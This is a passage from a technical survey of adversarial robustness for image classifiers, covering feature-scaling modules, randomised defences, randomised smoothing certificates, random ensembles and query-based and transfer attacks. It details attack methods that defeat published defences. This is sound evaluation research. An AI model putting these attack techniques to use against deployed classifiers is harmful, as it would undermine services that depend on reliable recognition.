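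A few researchers have tried to filter features without adversarial training. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, changed only the first layer of a network. In a ResNet-20, they enlarged that layer's filters from 3×3 to 15×15, increased their number from 16 to 256 and added a step that keeps the largest value in each 5×5 window. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.4% to 55.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 83.1%. But the perturbation budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. A one-step attack also did slightly more damage than 40 steps of PGD, which is a mild sign of gradient masking. On ImageNet, the new layer was not enough by itself, and Suresh and colleagues combined it with adversarial training.

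The most recent of these modules scales the features instead of filtering them. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, call it A3. A small learned layer selects some of the channels, and the module computes

s = ln(1 + selected activation) / ln(1 + total activation)

where "activation" is the sum of absolute values. It then multiplies the selected channels by 1 − s and the others by s. If the total is 999 and the selected channels account for 99 of it, s is 2/3, so the selected channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two thirds.

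During training, the module also produces an amplified copy of the features, scaled by factors of 1 + s and 2 − s. One extra loss penalises the network if the attenuated features of an attacked image give a worse prediction than the amplified ones. A second pulls the logits for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the logits for the amplified copy. At test time the network uses only the attenuated features.

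Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with two architectures and three forms of adversarial training. They measured accuracy under several standard untargeted attacks, including AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Of the older modules, CAS suppresses channels it identifies as vulnerable, FSR separates out non-robust features and adjusts them, and FPCM rebalances fine and coarse detail.

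| Added to adversarial training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS (2021) | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| FSR (2023) | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| FPCM (2023) | 85.51% | 49.92% | 46.14% |
| A3 (2026) | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| A3, switched off after training | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |

A3 gained 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. CAS looked helpful under PGD and was harmful under AutoAttack.

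The last row of the table helps to explain A3's uneven gains. Switching the module off after training lowered accuracy by 7.1 points under PGD but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack, about the size of the sampling error for 10,000 images. So at test time the module mainly makes PGD less effective. Most of the improvement that holds under AutoAttack comes from training with A3 and its extra losses.

The same pattern affects where to put the module. Gonçalves and colleagues placed it after the last block of the ResNet-18 because earlier positions seemed less robust. Moving it to the first block lowered accuracy from 58.66% to 52.12% under PGD, but only from 47.28% to 47.02% under AutoAttack.

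A3 had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the compared modules in every CIFAR test. EMFF, a 2025 module that combines features from several layers according to their estimated uncertainty, beat A3 under two of the three training methods on Tiny ImageNet with the larger network. None of the attacks in these comparisons was designed to target A3's channel selection, so an adaptive attack might further reduce its remaining gain of about three points.

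## What randomness itself contributes

Random cropping, BaRT, mixup inference and DiffPure all draw fresh random numbers for each image, and their designers expected this to make the classifier harder to fool. Sitawarin and colleagues list three proposed explanations. Randomness may smooth away the irregular parts of the decision boundary, where many adversarial examples lie. It may act as an ensemble, because the defender combines predictions on several altered copies of the image. Or it may give the attacker a moving target. Only the last explanation depends on the attacker not knowing the draws in advance. Smoothing and ensembling should work about as well with a fixed list of random numbers, so researchers can test whether fresh draws matter by fixing the list.

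### Ordinary PGD with enough steps

Gao and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs EOT. They reran the published attack code on five defences that Athalye and colleagues or Tramèr and colleagues had already broken, but cut the random draws per step to one. For most of the defences, they also changed the step size or the number of steps. The table shows how many gradients each attack computed per image.

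| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients with one draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector based on random noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

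The k-winners-take-all defence is deterministic, but the original attack averaged gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the input because the loss was jagged. The detector adds noise to an image and flags the image if the prediction is unusually stable.

Ordinary PGD works here because each step uses a new draw, and many small steps together move the input in roughly the average direction. This fails when gradients from different draws point in very different directions, as in the earlier example where a pixel's gradient was +3 or −1 with equal probability and the signs cancelled out. In these five defences, the gradients evidently pointed in similar enough directions.

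To compare attacks fairly, Gao and colleagues held the total number of gradients constant. Against a defence that rotates images by up to 90 degrees either way, ten steps with five draws each and 50 steps with one draw each both fooled the classifier on 100% of images. Averaging gradients over several draws helped against heavy Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Targeted attacks against this noise succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws, and 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw.

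EOT is therefore useful against very noisy defences, including the tuned version of BaRT, but the early defences were not noisy enough for an attacker to need it.

### Robustness that comes from errors

Training on transformed images, as in BaRT, makes a network more invariant, so its label depends less on which transformation the defender draws. If the network were perfectly invariant, it would give t(x) the same label as x for every transformation t, and the transformation would have no effect on an attack. Gao and colleagues concluded that such defences lose their protection as the network becomes more invariant to the transformations.

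They proved this for a simple model. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier uses the sign of x to predict the class, and the attacker may shift x by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 before classification. The first two columns below come from Gao and colleagues. The third is the product of the first two and equals robust accuracy as defined earlier.

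| Version | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, same classifier | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The random shift makes the classifier more robust only by the measure in the middle column, and retraining and voting remove that gain. The last column stays the same throughout, so at this budget the defence protects no extra inputs on average and only causes more errors before the attack begins. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent robustness of random defences to the errors they introduce.

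Experiments on Imagenette, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a vote over 500 random draws, showed the same pattern. With up to six BaRT transforms, fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, and attacks on the fine-tuned network succeeded nearly every time. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost always failed before fine-tuning and succeeded much more often afterwards. The failures before fine-tuning are weak evidence of security, because a network that cannot classify noisy images is also hard to steer towards a chosen label.

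### Fixing the random numbers

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested the moving-target explanation directly in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They made three defences deterministic by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so that each image received the same noise every time. They then attacked the random and deterministic versions on CIFAR-10 with the same implementation of PGD.

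One of the three was randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five copies, compared with 100 in the original defence. Another defence adds noise once and then uses an energy-based model to move the image towards more probable ones. Its two versions also gave almost identical results, whether the defender ran the process once, twice or five times. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the measured robustness of smoothing comes from combining several predictions, and that of the energy-based defence comes from the refinement step.

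DiffPure, by contrast, kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and using three matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues took this to mean that the denoiser provides most of the protection. However, 88% is almost DiffPure's clean accuracy, and later attacks reduced its robust accuracy to about 46%, so the attack on the random version was clearly weak. Fixing the noise may have exposed an existing weakness by giving PGD a steady gradient, or it may have created a new one by letting the attacker fit the perturbation to that particular noise. Testing the fixed-seed adversarial examples on the random version would help distinguish these explanations.

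*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can, in principle, replace a randomised classifier with a deterministic one that is about as robust. The defender draws t sets of random numbers in advance, reuses them for every input and takes a majority vote over the t predictions. If t is large enough, the resulting classifier is very likely to have an error rate under attack close to that of the randomised one. The required t grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has, which can still be large. A CIFAR-10 image has 17³⁰⁷² possible changes of whole pixel levels within 8/255, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700.

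Deterministic defences are also easier to check for obfuscated gradients. Lucas and colleagues proposed testing every point on a grid in a one- to six-dimensional slice of the 3,072-dimensional space around a CIFAR-10 image. With nine points per axis, the grid has at most 9⁶ = 531,441 points. They then ran PGD inside the same slice. If the grid search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the defence probably obfuscates its gradients.

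On an undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts found an adversarial example for every image that any of the searches showed to be vulnerable. On a k-winners-take-all network, it succeeded on 91% of such images, and on only 83% when searching in six dimensions. The six-dimensional grid search succeeded on all of them. The grid covers too little of the space to prove a defence secure, but it provides a check that does not depend on gradients.

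Tramèr and colleagues had similarly written in 2020 that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless the defence uses it in a principled way.

### Attackers who try again

Randomness helps an attacker who can query the defence repeatedly. If the defence draws new random numbers for each query, the attacker can submit the same image until it gets a wrong label. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor". The attacker needs only the label from each attempt, not gradients or a new perturbation.

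If the defence labels an image correctly with probability p on each draw, the probability that it labels the image correctly on all N draws is pᴺ. With a 10% error rate per draw, the chance of at least one error in 20 draws is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This is the error probability that made AutoAttack stop too early on BaRT. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image but can still submit different ones.

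Lucas and colleagues measured the effect by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping them into votes. Even with 100 copies per vote, randomised smoothing was less accurate under repeated attempts than the fixed-seed version.

Evaluations differ widely in how many wrong labels they require to count an attack as successful. The table gives the chance that an image meets each criterion, assuming independent draws.

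| Chance of a wrong label per draw | Wrong on all 10 | Wrong on at least 9 of 10 | Wrong at least once in 10 | Wrong at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 10% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 65.1% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 73.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on random resizing and padding as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the image ten times out of ten. Against Pixel Deflection, Athalye and Carlini required the attacker's chosen label on nine out of ten random draws. The DiffHammer team also reported how often an image was misclassified at least once in ten purifications. An image with a 50% error rate would almost always count as safe under the first two rules and as broken under the third, while average accuracy would score it as half correct.

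*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that the only fair way to evaluate a randomised defence is by its average output over all random draws. It defines the defended classifier as this expected output, which is deterministic, and requires attackers to average over enough draws to approximate it before they declare success. This is reasonable if the defender also averages over many draws. A defender who uses only one draw has deployed a different classifier, which can make mistakes that the average would not.

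The right criterion depends on how many attempts the application allows an attacker. Average accuracy gives the chance of stopping a single attempt, but if the attacker can retry indefinitely, one failure may be enough. Evaluators who use the at-least-once rule also need to test clean images the same way, because a 1% error rate on clean images produces at least one error in 18% of 20-try tests without any attack (first row of the table).

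Taking a majority vote over several random draws reduces errors as long as each draw is more likely than not to give the correct label. With two classes and a 10% error rate per draw, a vote over 11 draws is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of at least one error in 20 such votes is about 0.6%. But if the error rate per draw is 60%, the vote is wrong about 75% of the time.

### A guarantee from averaging over noise

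The best case for adding noise is randomised smoothing, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g that returns the label f is most likely to give when the image has Gaussian noise added:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

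Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. Suppose f gives the most likely class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. The theorem states that g gives the same label for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is

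R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73

No attack within that distance can change the label g assigns, however much the attacker knows. Unlike the robust accuracies reported so far, this figure does not depend on the strength of the attacks found.

The guarantee works because a small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy images. The clouds around x and x + δ overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ, so a class that wins easily in one must still do well in the other. To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would lose the most support when the cloud moves. For two classes, it has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its probability of still giving the original class is

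Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers this probability to 61% at worst, so the original class remains the more likely one. The worst-case probability reaches 50% at a length of 0.64. This is shorter than 0.73 because, with only two classes, the other class has the whole remaining 10%.

The same calculation explains why voting looked useless in the simple model of Gao and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing a linear classifier gives back the same classifier. The classifier in the simple model is linear, so voting restores the undefended boundary. A neural network's boundary is irregular, and averaging over noise can improve it.

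For any image, g has one fixed label. The defender draws random noise only to estimate that label, so the guarantee comes from averaging rather than from keeping the draws secret. However, Lucas and colleagues point out that reusing one fixed set of noise loses the formal certificate, because an attacker who knows the set could optimise against it.

### What the certificate costs and covers

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. They took p_B to be 1 − p_A. This procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for an image.

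Certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the defence abstain often by pushing the vote towards an even split.

The number of copies sampled also limits the certifiable radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the defender can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, or about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify, as the ImageNet results show. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

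| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, and 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

These radii are small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet lets the attacker change all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by up to 4/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, a certificate of radius 1.0 covers a change of only about two-thirds of a level.

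The certificate is restricted to Euclidean distance because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, which makes the proof depend only on the length of the perturbation. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius R is tight, meaning that for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would change its smoothed label. A larger guarantee would need more information about f or a different kind of noise. The smoothed network may well resist some attacks beyond R, but the certificate does not cover them.

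In higher-resolution images, people and classifiers can still recognise an object under stronger noise, so the defender can use a larger σ and certify larger radii.

### Putting a denoiser in front

Cohen and colleagues had to train their classifier on noisy images because ordinary classifiers fail on them. In 2020 Salman and colleagues avoided this with denoised smoothing, which adds noise η, removes it with a denoiser D and then applies a standard classifier f. The smoothed prediction is the most likely value of f(D(x + η)). The guarantee still holds because the theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to D and f combined.

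Carlini and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe it, the defender picks the diffusion time at which the model expects the same amount of noise as smoothing adds:

√((1 − α(t))/α(t)) = σ

For σ = 0.5 in the diffusion model's own pixel units, α is 0.8. The defender multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 and runs the denoiser once. A single pass is much faster than the usual chain of denoising steps and avoids the errors that build up over those steps.

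DiffPure begins with the same scaling and noise, so a vote over enough DiffPure runs would also have a certificate. On CIFAR-10, its noise corresponds to σ ≈ 0.17 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.39 even if 99% of runs agree. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, far outside that radius.

A single pass leaves some error because the denoiser never predicts the noise perfectly. If η̂ is its estimate of the noise η, the classifier receives x + η − η̂ instead of x. Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier to tolerate this error. For each training image, they drew random noise, adjusted it by one gradient step to increase the classifier's loss, denoised the noisy image and trained on the result. This resembles adversarial training, except that the gradient step alters the noise instead of the image.

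The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii. The first row comes from Cohen and colleagues and the others from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images, no denoiser | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser and standard classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| The same, with the classifier trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
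| The same, trained on the hardest noise | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has risen by 25 points since 2019, but better networks may account for much of this. The later rows use a newer, larger classifier and a denoiser with 552 million parameters. They also come from only 100 test images, which gives each figure a standard error of three to five points, so the ranking of the last two rows is uncertain at some radii.

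On CIFAR-10, the denoiser does not help at every radius. SmoothAdv uses no denoiser and trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against its smoothed version. It certifies 74.9% of images at radius 0.25, compared with 69.6% for the newer, denoiser-based method of Hedayatnia and colleagues. At radius 1.0, SmoothAdv certifies 39.6% and the newer method certifies 46.6%.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to several denoising steps, guided by the submitted image. On ImageNet, one version had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared. Taking a vote over five runs, rather than using a single run, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

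### Can a random mixture beat the best single classifier?

A random transformation turns one network into a mixture of classifiers, because each draw t gives a different function f(t(x)). Theorists have studied such mixtures as a game between a defender who chooses classifiers and an attacker who chooses perturbations.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization matters* for choosing at random among several classifiers. The attacker in their model incurs a small penalty, either for each input it changes or for how far it moves them, so it alters only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The defender can respond by reversing the labels it assigns in the strip those inputs left, but the attacker then changes its plan, and neither side settles on a strategy. They proved that for every deterministic classifier in this game, some random mixture does better.

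One defence uses a mixture of two networks, the second trained on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this attack was flawed because it followed the average gradient of the two networks, as EOT does. Suppose one linear classifier changes its label when the input moves 0.9 to the right, and another when it moves 0.9 upwards. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can fool one of them by moving right or up, which halves the mixture's accuracy. But the average gradient points diagonally, so a full step moves the input only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither.

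Their own attack goes through the networks one at a time and keeps a change to the input if it does not raise the mixture's average accuracy. Under this attack, mixtures trained with Pinot and colleagues' method did worse than a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, in each of five architectures. The theorem may still be correct for the penalised attacker it assumes, but the experiment no longer supports it.

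*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random mixture is never less robust than its weakest member. The attacker must use one perturbation against all the members, and that perturbation cannot be more effective against any member than one designed for that member alone. Averaging the members' scores does not guarantee this, and the paper constructs two linear classifiers whose average is less robust than either. A mixture can still do worse than a separate adversarially trained network if its members are weak.

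In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023), Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues set out to reconcile the conflicting results. They gave conditions under which a random mixture of classifiers is more robust than every classifier in the set it draws from. They also showed that, when there are only two classes, some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as the mixture, though it may lie outside that set.

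Suppose a random classifier answers "cat" with probability p(x) and "dog" otherwise. A deterministic version uses a fixed threshold τ and answers "cat" whenever p(x) is above τ. For a picture of a cat, let p_min be the lowest value of p(x) that the attacker can reach. Under attack, the random classifier is correct with probability p_min, while the deterministic one is correct if τ is below p_min. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a share p_min of them meet this condition. The same reasoning applies to dogs. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers are therefore exactly as robust as the random one, so at least one of them must be as robust or more so.

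A threshold of one half is a majority vote over the random draws, though another threshold may do better. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the deterministic classifiers that correspond to random ensembles and to noise added to the input or the network's parameters. With two classes, a defender can therefore be as robust as possible against an unpenalised attacker without answering at random, but may need many draws to estimate p(x).

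The threshold argument does not carry over directly to more than two classes, because a single number can no longer order all the possible answers. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) note that most of the theory covers only two classes, and they begin to extend it using graph theory.

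## Attackers who can only query the model or train a copy

Most of the attacks so far used the classifier's weights. A company that offers a classifier as an online service can keep its weights secret, so a random transformation might be worth having there even if it fails against a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights has three options:

- Transfer: train a substitute model, build adversarial examples on it and submit them to the service.
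- Score-based attack: if the service returns class probabilities, change the image slightly, see how the probabilities move, and use this to estimate a gradient or to keep only the changes that help.
- Label-only attack: if the service returns just a label, start from an image that already gets a wrong label and move it towards the original, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

### How noise spoils a gradient estimate

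A score-based attacker tries to lower the margin m(x), which is the probability of the true class minus that of the strongest wrong class. The attacker picks a random direction u, takes a small probing step μ and computes

[m(x + μu) − m(x)] / μ

This finite difference estimates the slope of the margin along u. Many such estimates together give an approximate gradient.

Suppose a step of μ = 0.01 lowers the margin from 0.60 to 0.58, so the slope is −2. Now the defender adds fresh noise to every query, which shifts each answer by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the two errors are −0.02 and +0.03, the attacker sees 0.58 and 0.61 and computes a slope of +3, which has the wrong sign. The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers:

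| Repeats of each query | Queries per estimate | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36% |
| 10 | 20 | 13% |
| 25 | 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.02% |

Halving the error takes four times as many queries. The attacker can use fewer queries by taking a longer probing step. If the margin keeps falling at the same rate, a step of 0.05 lowers it by 0.10, and two queries give the wrong sign only 4% of the time. But the slope may change over the longer distance, which limits how long the step can be.

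The error of 0.04 is realistic. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) measured it on CIFAR-10 after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

### Small noise against score-based attacks

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the same defence and found that its effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise ν to the attacker's step μ. Their upper bound on the queries an attack needs grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, the bound is about six times as high when ν equals μ and about 860 times as high when ν is 20 times μ. However, a higher upper bound does not prove that the attack needs more queries.

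The attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and up to 10,000 queries per image. Averaging the results of repeated queries helped some attacks even within the same query limit. Square attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that lower the margin. With noise of 0.02, it failed on 35.3% of ImageNet images when it made each query once, and on 17.1% when it made each query ten times. NES, which uses finite differences, did slightly worse with ten repeats because they left it fewer steps. Its probing step in this test was only a twentieth of the noise.

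In another comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned the step and the number of repeats for seven attacks. The table shows how often the most successful of the seven failed.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, best attack fails | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, best attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 0% | 74.9% | 0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 5.0% | 73.0% | 10.1% |
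| Noise of 0.05, network fine-tuned on noisy images | 92.4% | 37.8% | 71.2% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 47.6% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% |

Noise alone gave little protection. On ImageNet, Square attack's successful runs took an average of only 82 queries with the noise, compared with 77 without it, probably because the attack's large patches change the score more than the noise does. Noise helped more in the last row, where it raised an adversarially trained network's robustness by more than 20 points, whereas several random defences made such networks less robust against white-box attacks. This gain might shrink if the attacker could make more than 10,000 queries.

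Byun and colleagues reported much better results for noise alone. Noise of 0.01 lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 75.5% and cut the average success rate of six attacks, each allowed 20,000 queries, from 87.9% to 10.0%. Random resizing and padding cut that rate to 22.5%. But the six attacks did not include Square attack, and the perturbation budget was smaller, an ℓ2 length of 5 compared with up to 19 in the ImageNet tests above.

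They also argued that averaging cannot fully undo the noise, because the average output on noisy images differs from the output on the clean image. For the function F(x) = x·x, noise with standard deviation 0.01 raises the average output by about 15 on an ImageNet-sized image. But the increase is the same for every x, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another. The attacker also doesn't need the clean output, since the service classifies the noisy image.

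### Attacks that need only labels

HopSkipJump, a strong label-only attack, uses a binary search to find a point on the decision boundary between the original image and a misclassified one. It then queries random points nearby to estimate the boundary's orientation, takes a step and searches again. A single wrong label can make the binary search end at the wrong point. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, found that randomly changing 5% of the returned labels made HopSkipJump's perturbations almost four times as large on MNIST.

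They redesigned the attack for noisy answers. Along the line between the two images, PopSkipJump models the probability of the original label as an S-shaped curve. After each answer it updates its estimates of the curve's position, steepness and noise level, then queries the point that should be most informative. It uses these estimates to calculate how many nearby points it must query to find the boundary's direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. If the service flips a share e of its labels at random, that number grows by a factor of

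1 / (1 − 2e)²

The factor is about 1.2 for 5% of labels, 4 for 25% and 100 for 45%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several kinds of randomness, including Gaussian noise and random cropping and resizing. After the same number of iterations, its perturbations were about as small as HopSkipJump's on the undefended classifier. They concluded that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to label-only attacks. However, the attack could need a million queries per image at high noise levels. They measured the distance to the point where the two labels are equally likely, so causing an error reliably would require a slightly larger change.

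Noise looks more useful if queries are limited. When Byun and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with noise of 0.01, HopSkipJump succeeded on 31.0% of images with 200,000 queries per image. Taking a majority vote over 20 repeats of each query raised this to 46.6% with the same total number of queries. Without the noise, the attack succeeded on 89.2% of images with 5,000 queries. They did not test an attack that adapts to the noise as PopSkipJump does.

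### Misleading answers instead of random ones

Two defences from 2026 avoid randomness because attackers can average it away or exploit it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) alters the scores so that the attacker sees either a high or a low value of the loss. It uses a deterministic rule to choose between them, because if the choice were random, an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. This would take three queries on average if the two were equally likely, and about ten if one appeared 10% of the time.

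Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) also propose a deterministic defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. It adjusts the returned probabilities, within a limit on the total adjustment, so that their gradient points away from the direction that would help the attacker. They report state-of-the-art robustness against score-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of clean accuracy. But the defence never changes the top class, so a label-only attacker gets the same answers as from an undefended model.

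### A perfect copy without the defence

None of these measures disrupts an attacker who builds adversarial examples on another model. The best possible substitute is the defender's own network without the transformation, which is what a gray-box attacker has. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, studied three random defences against this attacker and a white-box one:

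- cropping and rescaling, as proposed by Guo and colleagues;
- region-based classification, which in its original form takes a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies of the image;
- randomised squeezing, their own proposal, which adds noise to every pixel and then rounds the colours or smooths the image.

The table gives their gray-box results on ImageNet, averaged over nine attacks. The two columns come from different sets of images, so accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy.

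| Transformation | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| 5-bit colour | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| Noise | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| Noise, then 5-bit colour | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| Noise, then median filter | 57.0% | 66.5% |

Adding noise and rounding the colours worked barely better than adding noise alone, and a deterministic median filter did as well as either. Defending against this attacker therefore did not require randomness. The comparison with cropping is weak because Sharad and colleagues took the gray-box accuracy for cropping from Guo and colleagues' paper, which used a different network.

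They also write in their abstract that randomness can be effective against black-box attacks, but every attacker in their experiments had the network's weights. These white-box attacks defeated all three defences, although more noise slowed the attacks. Against randomised squeezing, reaching a 60% probability for the attacker's chosen class took about 45 iterations with moderate noise and 140 with strong noise. They suggest that this delay may be enough when an attacker has little time. The extra iterations add little work for an attacker who can compute gradients directly, but more for one who needs many queries to estimate each gradient.

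### Training a substitute

Mahmood and colleagues tested attackers who have to train their own copy. In *Beware the Black-Box*, they attacked nine defences, including BaRT, which applies several random transforms in sequence. Their adaptive attacker has some of the defender's training images and asks the defended classifier to label them. The attacker then:

1. trains a small network on those labels;
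2. makes a slightly altered copy of each image, using the small network's gradients;
3. asks the defence to label the copies too, and trains again on the larger set.

An attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has used 400,000 labelled images after four rounds of training. A weaker attacker trains a substitute on the original labels and never queries the defence. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an untargeted iterative attack with momentum, the strongest of the six methods run on the substitute.

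| Attacker's training images | No defence | BaRT, 1 transform | BaRT, 4 transforms | BaRT, 10 transforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 89.6% | 73.3% | 46.8% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 68.6% | 52.5% | 38.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 47.7% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 42.1% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 39.8% | 44.3% | 38.2% |
| 100%, no queries | 38.4% | 47.3% | 44.5% | 36.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 92.8% | 85.7% | 75.1% | 48.7% |

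BaRT's largest gain was 18.4 points, with four transforms against the strongest attacker, but using four transforms also lowered clean accuracy by 17.7 points. With ten transforms, most of the errors came from the transforms. The Carlini–Wagner attack barely affected the undefended network, which kept 98.6% accuracy on the attacked images, but BaRT with ten transforms kept only 58.1%. Part of this loss may be due to the network used, since Rathbun and colleagues later reported much higher clean accuracy with the same number of transforms.

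Querying helped the attacker much more against the undefended network than against BaRT with four or ten transforms. BaRT's random labels may have made it harder to copy, but an attacker could do about as well without querying it.

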